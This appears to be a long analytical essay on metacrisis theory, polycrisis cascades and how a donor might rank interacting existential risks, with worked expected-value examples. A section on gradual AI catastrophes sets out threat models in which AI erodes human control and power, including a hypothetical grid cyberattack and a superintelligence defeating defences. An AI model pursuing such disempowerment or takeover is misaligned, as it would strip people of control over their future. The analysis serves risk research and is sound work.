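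The multipolar trap keeps the rivalry going. In such a trap, each party gains by doing something that harms everyone, and falls behind if it alone refrains. A factory that pours its waste into a river saves money, so its competitors must do the same or charge more, and eventually the fish die. Societies have often recovered from such damage, but Schmachtenberger worries that technology can now make it permanent.

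Jim Rutt, the host, suggested a less drastic remedy, in which democratic governments restrain the market with a few strong rules. He proposed a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises by $10 a year to $200, a 200 per cent tax on advertising, and a tariff on goods from countries that refuse to tax carbon. Schmachtenberger replied that such reforms cannot work even in principle. He argued that politicians need money and allies, so companies that stand to lose from a law will pay to weaken it or will move abroad. He said tariffs would fail too, because if the United States penalised Chinese goods, Brazil and Russia could keep buying them, and American voters would want the law repealed. He added that no outside body can compel a state that has nuclear weapons.

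These are good reasons to expect that regulation will come under constant pressure and often fail, but they don't show that it must fail. Rutt's tariff works if it makes the cost of defection greater than the gain. Whether it does depends on the amounts involved, so a general argument about the nature of governments can't settle the question.

### Two bad attractors and a third

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Schmachtenberger thinks global civilisation is heading for one of two attractors, which Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor* summarises as "chaotic breakdown" and "oppressive authoritarian control". The notes to Your Undivided Attention's podcast *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) give China's digital authoritarianism as an example of control and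 Western states' failure to restrain markets as an example of chaos. Benjamin Life's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* paraphrases him as saying that the obvious cure for each outcome pushes civilisation towards the other.

The dilemma is most serious for weapons that a single person could build. Suppose that anyone could engineer a pandemic at home and that one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, wanted to. A surveillance system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight, so governments would have a reason to watch everyone more closely. Governments have intermediate options for technologies that need rare materials or specialist suppliers. They already control plutonium, for example, without monitoring every citizen. Neither of Schmachtenberger's two attractors covers such arrangements.

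The third attractor is supposed to prevent catastrophe without oppression. Your Undivided Attention describes it as the people themselves, "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology". Schmachtenberger has suggested alternative voting systems, AI tools for collective decisions and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as possible steps towards it. These could plausibly help a country agree on rules for AI companies. They would do less about the 800 people, because even an education that changed the minds of 99 per cent of them would leave eight. A free and wise society would still need some way to stop those eight, and would have to decide how much surveillance to accept.

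### Outer and inner versions

Other theorists place the root cause elsewhere. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, a history of the concept, traces the idea to a 1970 Club of Rome document, which described a "meta-system of problems" that no one could solve piece by piece. *Metacrisis* divides recent theories into "outer" ones, which stress economic and structural causes, and "inner" ones, which stress psychology and culture. Schmachtenberger's theory is mainly outer, as is that of Nate Hagens, a former financier who emphasises the economy's dependence on a temporary supply of fossil fuels.

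Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster and co-founder of the organisation Perspectiva, puts more emphasis on people's inner lives. His 2021 essay *Tasting the Pickle* describes four patterns in the metacrisis: socio-emotional, epistemic, educational and spiritual. Rowson accepts that collective action problems matter, but he cites Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources successfully, and argues that their ability to cooperate has roots in how people feel, learn and find meaning. He also doubts that anyone can map the whole crisis, since the territory is itself "full of maps". He wants people to develop a feel for what their own situation requires, much as a chess player sees a good move before calculating it.

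Others who look for an inner cause are more confident that they have found it. The educational theorist Zak Stein, who worked closely with Schmachtenberger, says the most pressing problems are "in our heads" and blames a failure to pass culture between generations. Stein, Mark Gafni and Ken Wilber, writing as David J. Temple, diagnose a "global intimacy disorder". Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell blame modernity's belief in material progress, rational individualism and the separation of humans from nature.

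The choice between these versions affects where money should go. If inner causes come first, education and contemplative practice look promising. Schmachtenberger doubts that they can work at scale while incentives stay the same, because an AI company that adopted a culture of wisdom and caution would lose its market to a less careful one. He is not entirely consistent about this, since How to Save the World's *What Might Have Been* quotes him as saying that "human intelligence, unbound by wisdom" is the cause of the metacrisis, which sounds much closer to Rowson's view. The list of outer causes also varies. Your Undivided Attention counts exponential technology as a third generator function, while Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* adds broken feedback loops and short-term incentives. The theorists agree that the risks share deep causes but disagree about what they are.

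### The argument in a forum dialogue

A fictional dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum presents the theory in terms familiar to effective altruists. Diego, who is developing an alignment technique, tells his manager Amina that he has lost hope in it because even if the first three advanced AI systems use it, the fourth may not. Amina answers that the aligned systems could stop the unaligned one.

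Diego then asks what would cause a company to release an unsafe system, and keeps asking for the cause behind each cause. They go from the company to the race between companies, and from the race to a collective action problem. Behind that, Diego finds a set of assumptions: that rivalry is human nature, that better technology is always good, and that markets will do what is right. He attributes these to modernity, the culture that has prevailed since the Enlightenment. His argument comes to this:

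1. As technology becomes more powerful and the world more interconnected, it becomes easier for humanity to destroy itself.
2. Present culture (society's implicit assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of the world) is too immature to manage this power.
3. The same immaturity lies behind the individual risks, including the AI race.
4. While it lasts, new technologies will keep creating new existential risks, and attempts to stop them one at a time will eventually fail.
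5. People can change the culture deliberately and soon enough.
6. Changing the culture would reduce all the risks at once, so it would be a very effective use of resources.

Diego gives the metacrisis 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability. Amina objects that it seems strange to call it a cause area, since it is on a different level of abstraction from the others. Diego comes to agree, or at least to think that it is a cause only in the sense that global priorities research is. He decides that he really wants effective altruists to use the metacrisis as a frame, which might lead them to drop some causes and create others.

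Using the metacrisis as a frame for assessing projects requires much less support than treating it as a cause to fund. Someone who accepts only that a shared race makes several risks worse already has a reason to check whether a project ignores the race. Your Undivided Attention gives the example of a campaign against elephant poaching that overlooks hunger, which may push poachers towards even more endangered animals. A donor who wants to fund work on the metacrisis itself must also believe that the risks have a common cause, that people can change it, and that changing it is the best use of the next dollar. Any of these could be false even if the ones before it were true.

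### Do the risks have a common cause?

One critic of the dialogue accepted the first premise but called the second "very weak", because "culture" covers many unlike things. Diego argues that certain background assumptions do harm, then says the same of symbols, values and tools for making sense of the world. Values probably matter far more than symbols to how the future goes. The complaint seems right. It also matters in practice, because a donor who learns that the culture is immature still doesn't know whether to fund schools, art or constitutional reform.

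The critic also pointed out that countries have often coordinated when it mattered, on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer). On this view, countries already know which tools work and should strengthen global institutions. These cases are evidence against the claim that present institutions can't cope. They are less reassuring about technologies that small groups could use in secret, because inspectors can find a chemical plant more easily than a home laboratory.

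The critic also objected to Diego's third premise, that assumptions lie behind the race, arguing that game theory describes pressures that exist however cooperative most people are. In a simple example, two companies each choose whether to be cautious or to race, and the numbers are the benefit to the company making the choice.

| | Competitor is cautious | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 3 | 1 |
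| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if both were cautious. This happens as long as each company prefers a higher score, even if neither believes that rivalry is human nature.

The dialogue's author replied that metacrisis thinkers would question the critic's confidence in game theory, and that accepting it as background has "a modernist vibe". This doesn't answer the objection, since a belief can be typical of modernity and still be true. A better reply is that culture helps determine the payoffs. If the leaders of both companies felt enough shame about racing to lower its payoff by 2, racing would yield 2 against a cautious competitor and 0 against a racing one, while caution would yield 3 and 1, so both would be cautious. A fine of 2 would have the same effect. If only one company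 felt the shame, it would be cautious and get 1 while its competitor raced and got 4. Values can therefore end a race, but only if nearly every serious competitor holds them, and a law may achieve the same result. The example supports Schmachtenberger's outer version of the theory more than Diego's.

The author also drew on lived experience to argue that modernity has caused a mental health crisis. The critic doubted this because mental health is hard to measure over time. The author conceded that studies had found no clear signal, but said the claim felt true of their own life and of many people around them. They added that even this exchange of comments was making their muscles tense, which seemed to them good evidence that social media can harm teenagers. The author concluded that we need both effective altruism and the metacrisis. They compared the first to analytical philosophy, where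 something is true because people can prove it, and the second to continental philosophy, where something is true because it feels true.

Experience of this kind can show that arguing online is stressful, and it can suggest what researchers should look for. But nobody alive remembers life before the Enlightenment, so it can't establish that people are more distressed now than they were then. A mental health crisis would also explain little about why companies race to build AI.

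The author argues, more usefully, that assumptions that work for building bridges and fighting malaria may fail in a fast-changing, interconnected world. This is a good reason for effective altruists to be less confident, and an equally good reason to be cautious about sweeping theories of civilisation.

The idea of a common cause is most defensible in a modest form. Competition contributes to several risks, including the AI race and the nuclear arms race, and Civilization Emerging qualifies "all" as "[almost] all" when describing which catastrophic risks share generator functions. However, a cause that several risks share isn't always a good place to intervene. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire brigades install alarms and enforce building codes because those are things they can change.

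### Will new technologies keep bringing new risks?

Diego's fourth premise, that people who keep rolling dice eventually lose, doesn't depend on what the root cause is. Suppose each dangerous new technology carries a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation, even after people have done their best to make it safe. The chance of surviving ten such technologies is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For fifty technologies it is about 8 per cent. Schmachtenberger similarly argues that if people prevent one catastrophe, another will soon threaten.

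This is a serious argument for looking beyond today's list of risks, but it assumes that the danger from each technology stays roughly constant. If people learned from each one, so that the risk halved every time (5 per cent, then 2.5, then 1.25), the chance of surviving an endless series would be about 90 per cent. Targeted work can contribute to this learning. A treaty body or a system for detecting new diseases may still be useful when the next technology arrives, and well-aligned AI might help with later risks. The risk could also rise as destructive technology gets cheaper. The argument therefore favours work with lasting benefits over work that helps only once, but a complete change of culture is just one way to get those benefits.

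Diego supports the premise by arguing that all civilisations so far have destroyed themselves, naming the Babylonians, the Romans, the Mongols and the Ottomans. He concludes that we should expect the present global civilisation to do the same. A commenter objected that these were states or dynasties. Outside pressure brought down or weakened some of them, and local competitors or internal revolts replaced them. Rome's fall may have led to a long economic decline in its region, but the commenter doubted that the others' did. Easter Island, a popular example that Schmachtenberger uses as a case of collapse through resource depletion, is also disputed. What Is Emerging's *rise of the emergentsia 2 feeling gobschmacht about the phase shift* cites evidence that European colonists more likely caused the collapse.

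The claim that every civilisation destroys itself is therefore unsupported. Its examples are also poor guides to the present. A global civilisation has no foreign conquerors, which makes collapse less likely than the historical record suggests, but it also has no neighbours to take over if it falls, which would make a collapse worse. The case for worrying about new technologies has to be based on the technologies themselves rather than on past collapses.

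Civilization Emerging goes further than Diego and calls the catastrophes "inevitable" as long as the generator functions remain. It also says that current methods cannot forecast how several complex systems and fast-moving technologies will interact. These claims are compatible, since one can predict that a gambler will go broke without knowing when. But that prediction requires knowing that the odds are against the gambler, and nobody has measured the odds for civilisation.

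### Can people change it?

Diego offers two reasons for hope. He sees a large appetite for change in the West, which might put the world near a tipping point where small groups can have big effects. He also thinks that culture moves faster than Amina supposes, and asks her about "skibidi toilet", an internet craze she doesn't understand. His point about speed is fair, but nobody set out to create a civilisational shift through skibidi toilet, and the premise requires people to steer the culture in a chosen direction.

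Leading theorists themselves doubt that the change needed can be achieved. *Reality Check* (2025), from the Civilization Research Institute, which Schmachtenberger co-founded, states as its main conclusion that no strategy capable of delivering that change has a historical precedent. According to The Wider Angle, Rowson agrees with the writer Meg Wheatley that people can't bring about large-scale systemic change, however often they call for it. A lack of precedent doesn't prove that something is impossible, since nobody had eradicated a human disease before smallpox, but it does mean that the case for the change being possible has to rest on a description of how it would happen. Civilization Emerging asserts that a civilisation without the generator functions is possible, and calls for a new philosophy of choice to guide the use of technology, but doesn't describe how to get there.

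It is also unclear what would count as success. A commenter trying to pin this down found four kinds of proposal: reforming systems, for instance through citizens' assemblies and a universal basic income; changing how people relate to themselves, through meditation or nonviolent communication; making plans that satisfy several schools of thought at once; and spreading books, workshops and ideas that help people coordinate. These would need different people and different tests, and one might be ten times as tractable as another, but Diego's single score of 2 out of 10 covers all of them. Amina also presses him hard on whether any could work before advanced AI arrives.

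### Is it the best use of the next dollar?

The same commenter argued that one solution to five problems is less likely to exist than several specialised solutions, and that extremely effective ideas are often specialised. If a remedy had an independent 50 per cent chance of working on each of five risks, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of working on all five. Advocates can answer that the chances aren't independent if the risks have one cause, because a remedy that removed the cause would work on every risk. Diego would also be satisfied with a partial solution that made the world "marginally less metacrisis-y".

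That is a good answer to the arithmetic, but only if the common cause is a strong one. If competition is only one of several things that make a pandemic likely, reducing it will leave most of the pandemic risk in place. The commenter's observation about specialised ideas is still a reason to expect a general remedy to reduce any given risk less than a measure designed for it would.

Diego's scores don't settle the matter, because he never says what a point is worth and doesn't score AI safety for comparison. Rough figures give a better idea of what he needs to show. Ord estimates the total risk at about one in six, with AI contributing 10 percentage points, so removing the cause of every risk would achieve at most about 1.7 times as much as removing the risk from AI. Diego guesses that at least ten times fewer people work explicitly on the metacrisis than on AI alignment. If we use ten and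 treat alignment as the whole of AI safety, these two advantages multiply to about 17. The metacrisis would then be the better cause if increasing the effort on each problem by the same percentage solved more than a seventeenth as large a share of the metacrisis as of AI risk.

That threshold is low, so poor tractability alone doesn't rule out work on the metacrisis. Counting risks after 2120 would lower it further. But nobody has shown that metacrisis work meets it. Diego made up his numbers, though he teases Amina for doing the same in her old estimate of systemic change.

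The neglectedness score is also too high. Another commenter had many friends who talk about systemic change and moving beyond competition, but who call themselves anarchists and name capitalism as the enemy. Teachers, religious groups, political parties and environmental campaigners have also long tried to change what people value. If the metacrisis includes all of modern culture, as a score of 10 for scale implies, their work counts, and the field is much larger than AI alignment. Counting only people who use the word "metacrisis" makes the field tiny, but the part of the problem that they alone are working on is also tiny. Diego combines the scale of the broad problem with the neglectedness of the narrow one, which is the same mistake as crediting work on AI-enabled coups with the scale of all AI risk.

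A sympathetic commenter also worried that the metacrisis frame seems to treat all the threats as equally serious when they increasingly are not. The theory doesn't require this. Competition could underlie both AI and nuclear risk while making AI far more dangerous, and a donor who accepted the theory could still give first to whatever slows the AI race.

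## What changes when risks interact?

Risks can affect each other even if they have no common cause. A war between nuclear powers could end cooperation on AI safety, and a severe pandemic could leave a government too weak to police its laboratories. To study such links, researchers only need to show that one event or condition changes the probability of another, not that one cause lies behind everything, as the metacrisis theory claims.

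The simplest kind of interaction involves what Ord calls a risk factor in *The Precipice*, a condition such as great-power war that makes several catastrophes more likely. Most of humanity might survive such a war, but the governments fighting it might rush untested AI systems into use or develop new biological weapons. An analyst who lists only the final catastrophes can easily overlook the war, because it raises the figures for AI and pandemics but has no entry of its own.

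### How a catastrophe unfolds

Risk lists usually sort catastrophes by their origin. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead sorts them by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. A critical system is one that humanity needs to survive in its current form, such as the food supply. A large asteroid could make that system fail. Nobody has the technology to deflect it, and after the impact dust would spread through the atmosphere and block the sun, so harvests would fail for longer than food stocks last.

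Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Food produced without sunlight would help after any of them, so studying each risk separately would undercount its benefit. Avin and colleagues think such food may deserve more attention than it gets, but they add that a measure does not become a higher priority just because it is relevant to several risks. Its cost and effectiveness also matter, as does the probability of each risk. If nuclear war accounted for nine-tenths of the danger from blocked sunlight, counting volcanoes and asteroids as well would raise the estimated benefit by only a ninth.

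Asking why prevention failed also separates cases that a list of hazards would group together. A pandemic might begin because a country spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory accidentally released a virus. The illness could be identical, but preventing it would require different measures. Some failures are institutional. For example, before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

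Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented at a conference in 2016, borrow a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness in the society it threatens, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, and a badly built town is vulnerable to it, but the town is exposed only if it stands in an earthquake zone. Because the formula multiplies the three, halving any one of them halves the risk.

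Liu and colleagues argue that existential risk researchers concentrate on hazards and so neglect "boring apocalypses", in which a fragile society slowly succumbs to shocks that a sturdier one would survive. They classify vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are inherent, such as the human need for food and air, and no law can remove them. Others come from omission, such as the lack of public investment in food for a volcanic winter. Others come from negligence. Farmers around the world rely on the same few staple crops, so one engineered crop disease could do enormous damage. Governments also maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, a nuclear power that plans to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack accepts a greater chance of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence.

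The formula is less useful for the most extreme hazards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable, which a resilient society would survive no better than a fragile one. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would be this kind of hazard. If it could defeat every possible defence, the only protection is to align it or not build it, and a narrow focus on the hazard is correct. If it would need to exploit weaknesses such as insecure power grids or laboratories that fill orders without checking them, fixing those weaknesses also reduces the risk from AI.

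One technology can also lower some risks while raising others. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It might also reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence because another country could hope to destroy them all in a first strike. A cost-effectiveness estimate that covered only pandemics would include the benefit but leave out both harms.

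### Polycrisis and cascades

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact so that their joint harm differs from the sum of their separate harms. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the term in the 1990s, but it became fashionable only after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Some critics said that the world had seen overlapping crises before and didn't need a new word for them, while others thought it drew attention away from capitalism. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) agree that people had been using the term as a buzzword, and try to turn it into a causal model.

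The model starts with a single system, such as finance. Stresses weaken the system over years or decades, and then a trigger, which takes days or months, pushes it out of its normal state. Lawrence and colleagues compare the system to a ball in a basin. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a smaller knock can send the ball over the edge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, institutions around the world had bought opaque products based on overvalued housing, which tied their fortunes together. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger.

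Crises in different systems can become linked in three main ways. A common stress may weaken several systems at once, as an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. One crisis may set off another, which is a domino effect. Or two crises may keep making each other worse, which is a feedback loop. The examples given by Lawrence and colleagues fit together into a cascade that starts with the climate and eventually returns to it:

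1. Warming disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes it more likely that an animal virus will infect a human.
2. The virus causes a pandemic. Hospitals cannot cope, and the failure of health care makes the pandemic worse.
3. Governments spend heavily to keep their economies going, which contributes to inflation. Inequality grows as well.
4. A war breaks out, and the war and the resulting sanctions disrupt supplies of food and energy.
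5. Economic hardship helps nationalist leaders to win power, and they withdraw from international cooperation.
6. Countries do less about climate change, so warming continues and another outbreak becomes more likely.

The pandemic, the inflation and the war all happened between 2020 and 2022. The links at either end are less certain. Saying that warming makes outbreaks more likely is a much weaker claim than saying that it caused Covid-19, and Lawrence and colleagues call the future part of their map "somewhat speculative". The war in step 4 also had its own causes, but it belongs in the cascade because it struck economies that the pandemic had already weakened.

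The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) recommends drawing both a domino diagram, which follows events along a timeline, and a feedback diagram, which shows the loops. Lawrence and colleagues suggest using such maps to find the most influential points. On their maps, the pandemic affects many other things, inflation is affected by many, and many of the loops pass through nationalism. But a count of arrows doesn't show how strong each link is or what it would cost to weaken it, and someone else might draw different arrows, so the maps alone don't show a donor that nationalism is a good target. Lawrence and colleagues make a similar criticism of the World Economic Forum's risk maps, which show only which risks tend to go together in the opinion of the business leaders and experts surveyed.

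Lawrence and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that the crises in a polycrisis "cannot be resolved individually". They count 2008–09 as a polycrisis because the financial crash coincided with problems in oil and food production. Yet by their own account, the financial crisis ended when central banks rescued commercial banks, slashed interest rates and pumped money into the economy, all of which are financial measures. They can fairly reply that years of weak growth followed and that many of the underlying stresses remained, but the financial measures still helped, even if they were incomplete.

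It is also unclear how relevant polycrises are to extinction. Lawrence and colleagues require only that a polycrisis "significantly degrade humanity's prospects", and their recent examples (the oil shocks of the 1970s, the financial crisis, and the combination of Covid-19, war and climate change) did not come close to killing a tenth of humanity. These cases are good evidence that crises spread between systems, but they provide little evidence about how often this would end in permanent collapse. The definition also leaves out near misses. Lawrence and colleagues do not count the Cuban Missile Crisis as a crisis, because it created a risk of great harm without causing it, but it is among the most important events on record for estimating the risk of nuclear war.

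### Gradual catastrophes from AI

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and cites Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The triggering event doesn't have to be large, and no AI system has to be superintelligent.

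She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. The initials of the background harms spell MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order. AI faults that nobody had worried about spread through hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, regional conflicts grow into wider wars, and civilisation may not recover.

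This is the stress-and-trigger model applied to AI. Its weakest point is the last step, since past societies have usually recovered from collapse or given way to others. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread quickly, but not that their effects are permanent, since most of the disrupted economies resumed growing within a couple of years. A better case for permanence would have to explain what prevents the survivors from rebuilding.

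Kasirzadeh also replies to the complaint that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful in practice. She considers the complexity an advantage because regulators can use it to identify what to monitor. She proposes combining central control of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. This is sensible, but monitoring helps only if someone knows which readings are dangerous, and she leaves those thresholds to later work.

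Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, this dependence on human work disappears.

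In one possible version of this process, companies hand more work and decisions to AI, and those that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so what people want has less influence on what companies produce. Governments begin to collect most of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders, and better surveillance makes protest easier to prevent. Meanwhile, AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems will not be enough.

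Disempowerment by AI can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but no longer have much influence over the future. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Both could count as existential catastrophes if the loss of control is permanent. Extinction forecasts leave out relative disempowerment, so a ranking based on them may understate the risk from AI.

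One objection is that people would notice and use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the government tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the problem to the state. People would keep their spending power but depend on a government that no longer needed them. They compare such governments to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and tend to be less accountable because they need little tax from their citizens.

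The comparison somewhat supports the argument but doesn't settle it. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. The deciding factor may therefore be whether strong institutions exist before the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions influence each other in ways that are "agnostic to human values", so companies can corrupt governments and governments can restrain companies. This is true, but it shows only that the influence can go either way. The argument that it will mostly go against people's interests depends on the claim that keeping humans involved is a competitive disadvantage.

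Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts assume society will slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as political movements against AI. He also stresses that people respond to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail, and fear of mass unemployment could likewise lead to strikes or bans before AI can do most jobs. He calls an abrupt social change caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

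The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and discusses the point at which stabilising feedback fails. Citizens in her account resist surveillance, but the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why they expect resistance to be difficult. But neither account shows that resistance must fail, and Jedlička is right that history contains many reversals. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't necessarily imply a safer future, because he thinks the conflict over AI could itself be severe.

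Recent modelling has not resolved the matter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of gradual loss of control, in which capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves people unable to pay for basic needs. The paper suggests managing the risk mainly "downstream", through how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. The flowchart shows the order of events, but a donor would still have to estimate how likely each step is. Jedlička mentions a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, but that model assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources, so it can't be used to test whether society would resist.

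Measurement may provide better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of the most popular media humans still create. These figures could support or weaken the theory. For example, if labour's share of income fell steeply in several democracies but voters kept winning generous redistribution and effective control of AI companies, the supposed link between economic usefulness and political power would look weak.

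### Adding a shared risk factor to the calculation

Expected value calculations can account for all of these interactions. In an example with invented figures, there is a 50 per cent chance of severe tension between the great powers, which makes both an AI catastrophe and a catastrophic pandemic more likely. The two catastrophes are independent of each other once we know whether the tension is present.

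| | Tension present | Tension absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Pandemic risk | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Risk of at least one catastrophe | 19.25% | 5.95% | 12.6% |

With tension, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.85 × 0.95, or 80.75 per cent, which leaves a risk of 19.25 per cent. Without tension, the same calculation gives a risk of 5.95 per cent. The two cases are equally likely, so the total risk is their average, 12.6 per cent.

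A donor can now compare two projects. A diplomatic project would cut the probability of tension from 50 to 40 per cent. The total risk would then be 0.4 × 19.25 + 0.6 × 5.95, or 11.27 per cent, a reduction of 1.33 percentage points. An AI safety project would cut AI risk by a tenth whether or not there is tension, to 13.5 per cent with tension and 4.5 per cent without. The total risk would then be 11.64 per cent, a reduction of 0.96 points. The diplomatic project reduces risk by about 1.4 times as much, so it is the better choice only if it costs less than about 1.4 times as much. If the AI project costs $100m, the diplomatic project is the better choice at $120m but not at $150m.

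Someone who thought only about AI would see no difference between the projects, since each lowers the average AI risk from 10 to 9 per cent. Diplomacy comes out ahead because it also lowers pandemic risk from 3 to 2.6 per cent. (The reductions in total risk are slightly smaller than these figures suggest because both catastrophes could happen, and preventing one of them does not help if the other happens anyway.)

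Ignoring the tension would hardly affect the estimate of total risk. An analyst who took the averages and treated the catastrophes as independent would get 12.7 per cent instead of 12.6. But the analyst would wrongly leave diplomacy off the list of options, or count only one of its benefits.

Risk factors also make it misleading to divide the total risk among causes. In this example, eliminating AI risk would remove 9.6 percentage points, eliminating pandemic risk 2.6 and eliminating the tension 6.65. These add up to 18.85 points, more than the 12.6 that could be removed, because the risk from tension is also counted as part of the AI and pandemic risk. A table that listed great-power war next to AI could still help a donor compare projects, but the sum of its rows would overstate the total risk.

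### Are the inputs good enough?

Systems thinkers can accept this arithmetic and still distrust the result. Lawrence and colleagues list several reasons why complex global systems are hard to predict. Many causes act at once, small changes can have disproportionate effects, and a system that has tipped into a new state often cannot return. Extreme outcomes are also more common than in a normal distribution. Trial and error is a poor guide in such conditions, because a harmful policy may seem to work until the system crosses a threshold, and by then it is too late to learn from the mistake. They say more research will reduce some of this uncertainty, but some may be impossible to remove.

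The example's result depends heavily on how much difference tension makes to the risks, which is harder to estimate than the average risk. Suppose that AI risk is 12 per cent with tension and 8 per cent without, and that pandemic risk is 3.5 per cent with tension and 2.5 per cent without. The averages are still 10 and 3 per cent, but diplomacy now removes only 0.48 percentage points while AI safety removes 0.97, so diplomacy must cost less than half as much to be the better choice. An overall forecast of 10 per cent for AI is consistent with both these figures and the original ones. Tension must also cause the difference in risk. If something else, such as an economic slump, produces both the tension and the danger, diplomats could calm the tension without reducing the danger.

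Feedback can also change how the two projects compare. Success in AI safety might reassure rival governments and so reduce the tension between them. If the AI project lowered the probability of tension from 50 to 47 per cent, it would remove 1.33 points of risk in total, as much as diplomacy would. The example also treats tension as either present or absent, although it comes in degrees. A modest improvement in relations might achieve nothing or might prevent a war.

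These are strong reasons not to trust a single figure, but they weaken the case for the systemic option as much as for the targeted one. Someone who cannot estimate how tension affects AI risk does not know whether reducing tension is a good way to make AI safer. It is also unsafe to assume that calculations undervalue systemic work because they leave out unknown links, since those links may not always make matters worse. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that one crisis sometimes dampens another, though they think this is less common. A deep recession, for example, might slow the AI race by cutting off investment.

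A donor can respond by repeating the calculation with different inputs and preferring projects that do well with most of them. This will sometimes favour projects that reduce vulnerability, because their value depends less on how a catastrophe begins. For example, food that grows without sunlight would be useful after a nuclear war whether it started with an AI race, a dispute over migration or a faulty radar.

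## Can psychology and cultivated judgement improve the ranking?

People choose the numbers in these calculations and which projects to compare. Research on bias suggests that they misjudge large, unfamiliar risks, which is a reason to calculate more. But there is also reason not to rely on calculation alone, because research on wisdom and practical skill suggests that people know things they can't easily write down as probabilities.

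The same person may feel no difference between a million deaths and a billion, yet be very good at spotting which colleague will cut corners. It is therefore useful to ask which judgements should be made by calculation.

### Errors that calculation might correct

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about AI, catalogues errors of judgement that psychologists have found and considers how they affect thinking about catastrophes. One is availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study of two newspapers, in which people's errors about causes of death correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective reporting. He also notes that people refuse even heavily subsidised flood insurance, perhaps because they can't imagine a flood worse than those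 they have lived through. Nobody has lived through an extinction, so people may underestimate that risk too.

Another error is scope neglect, where concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The worst catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, and Yudkowsky thinks that much larger numbers trigger a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.

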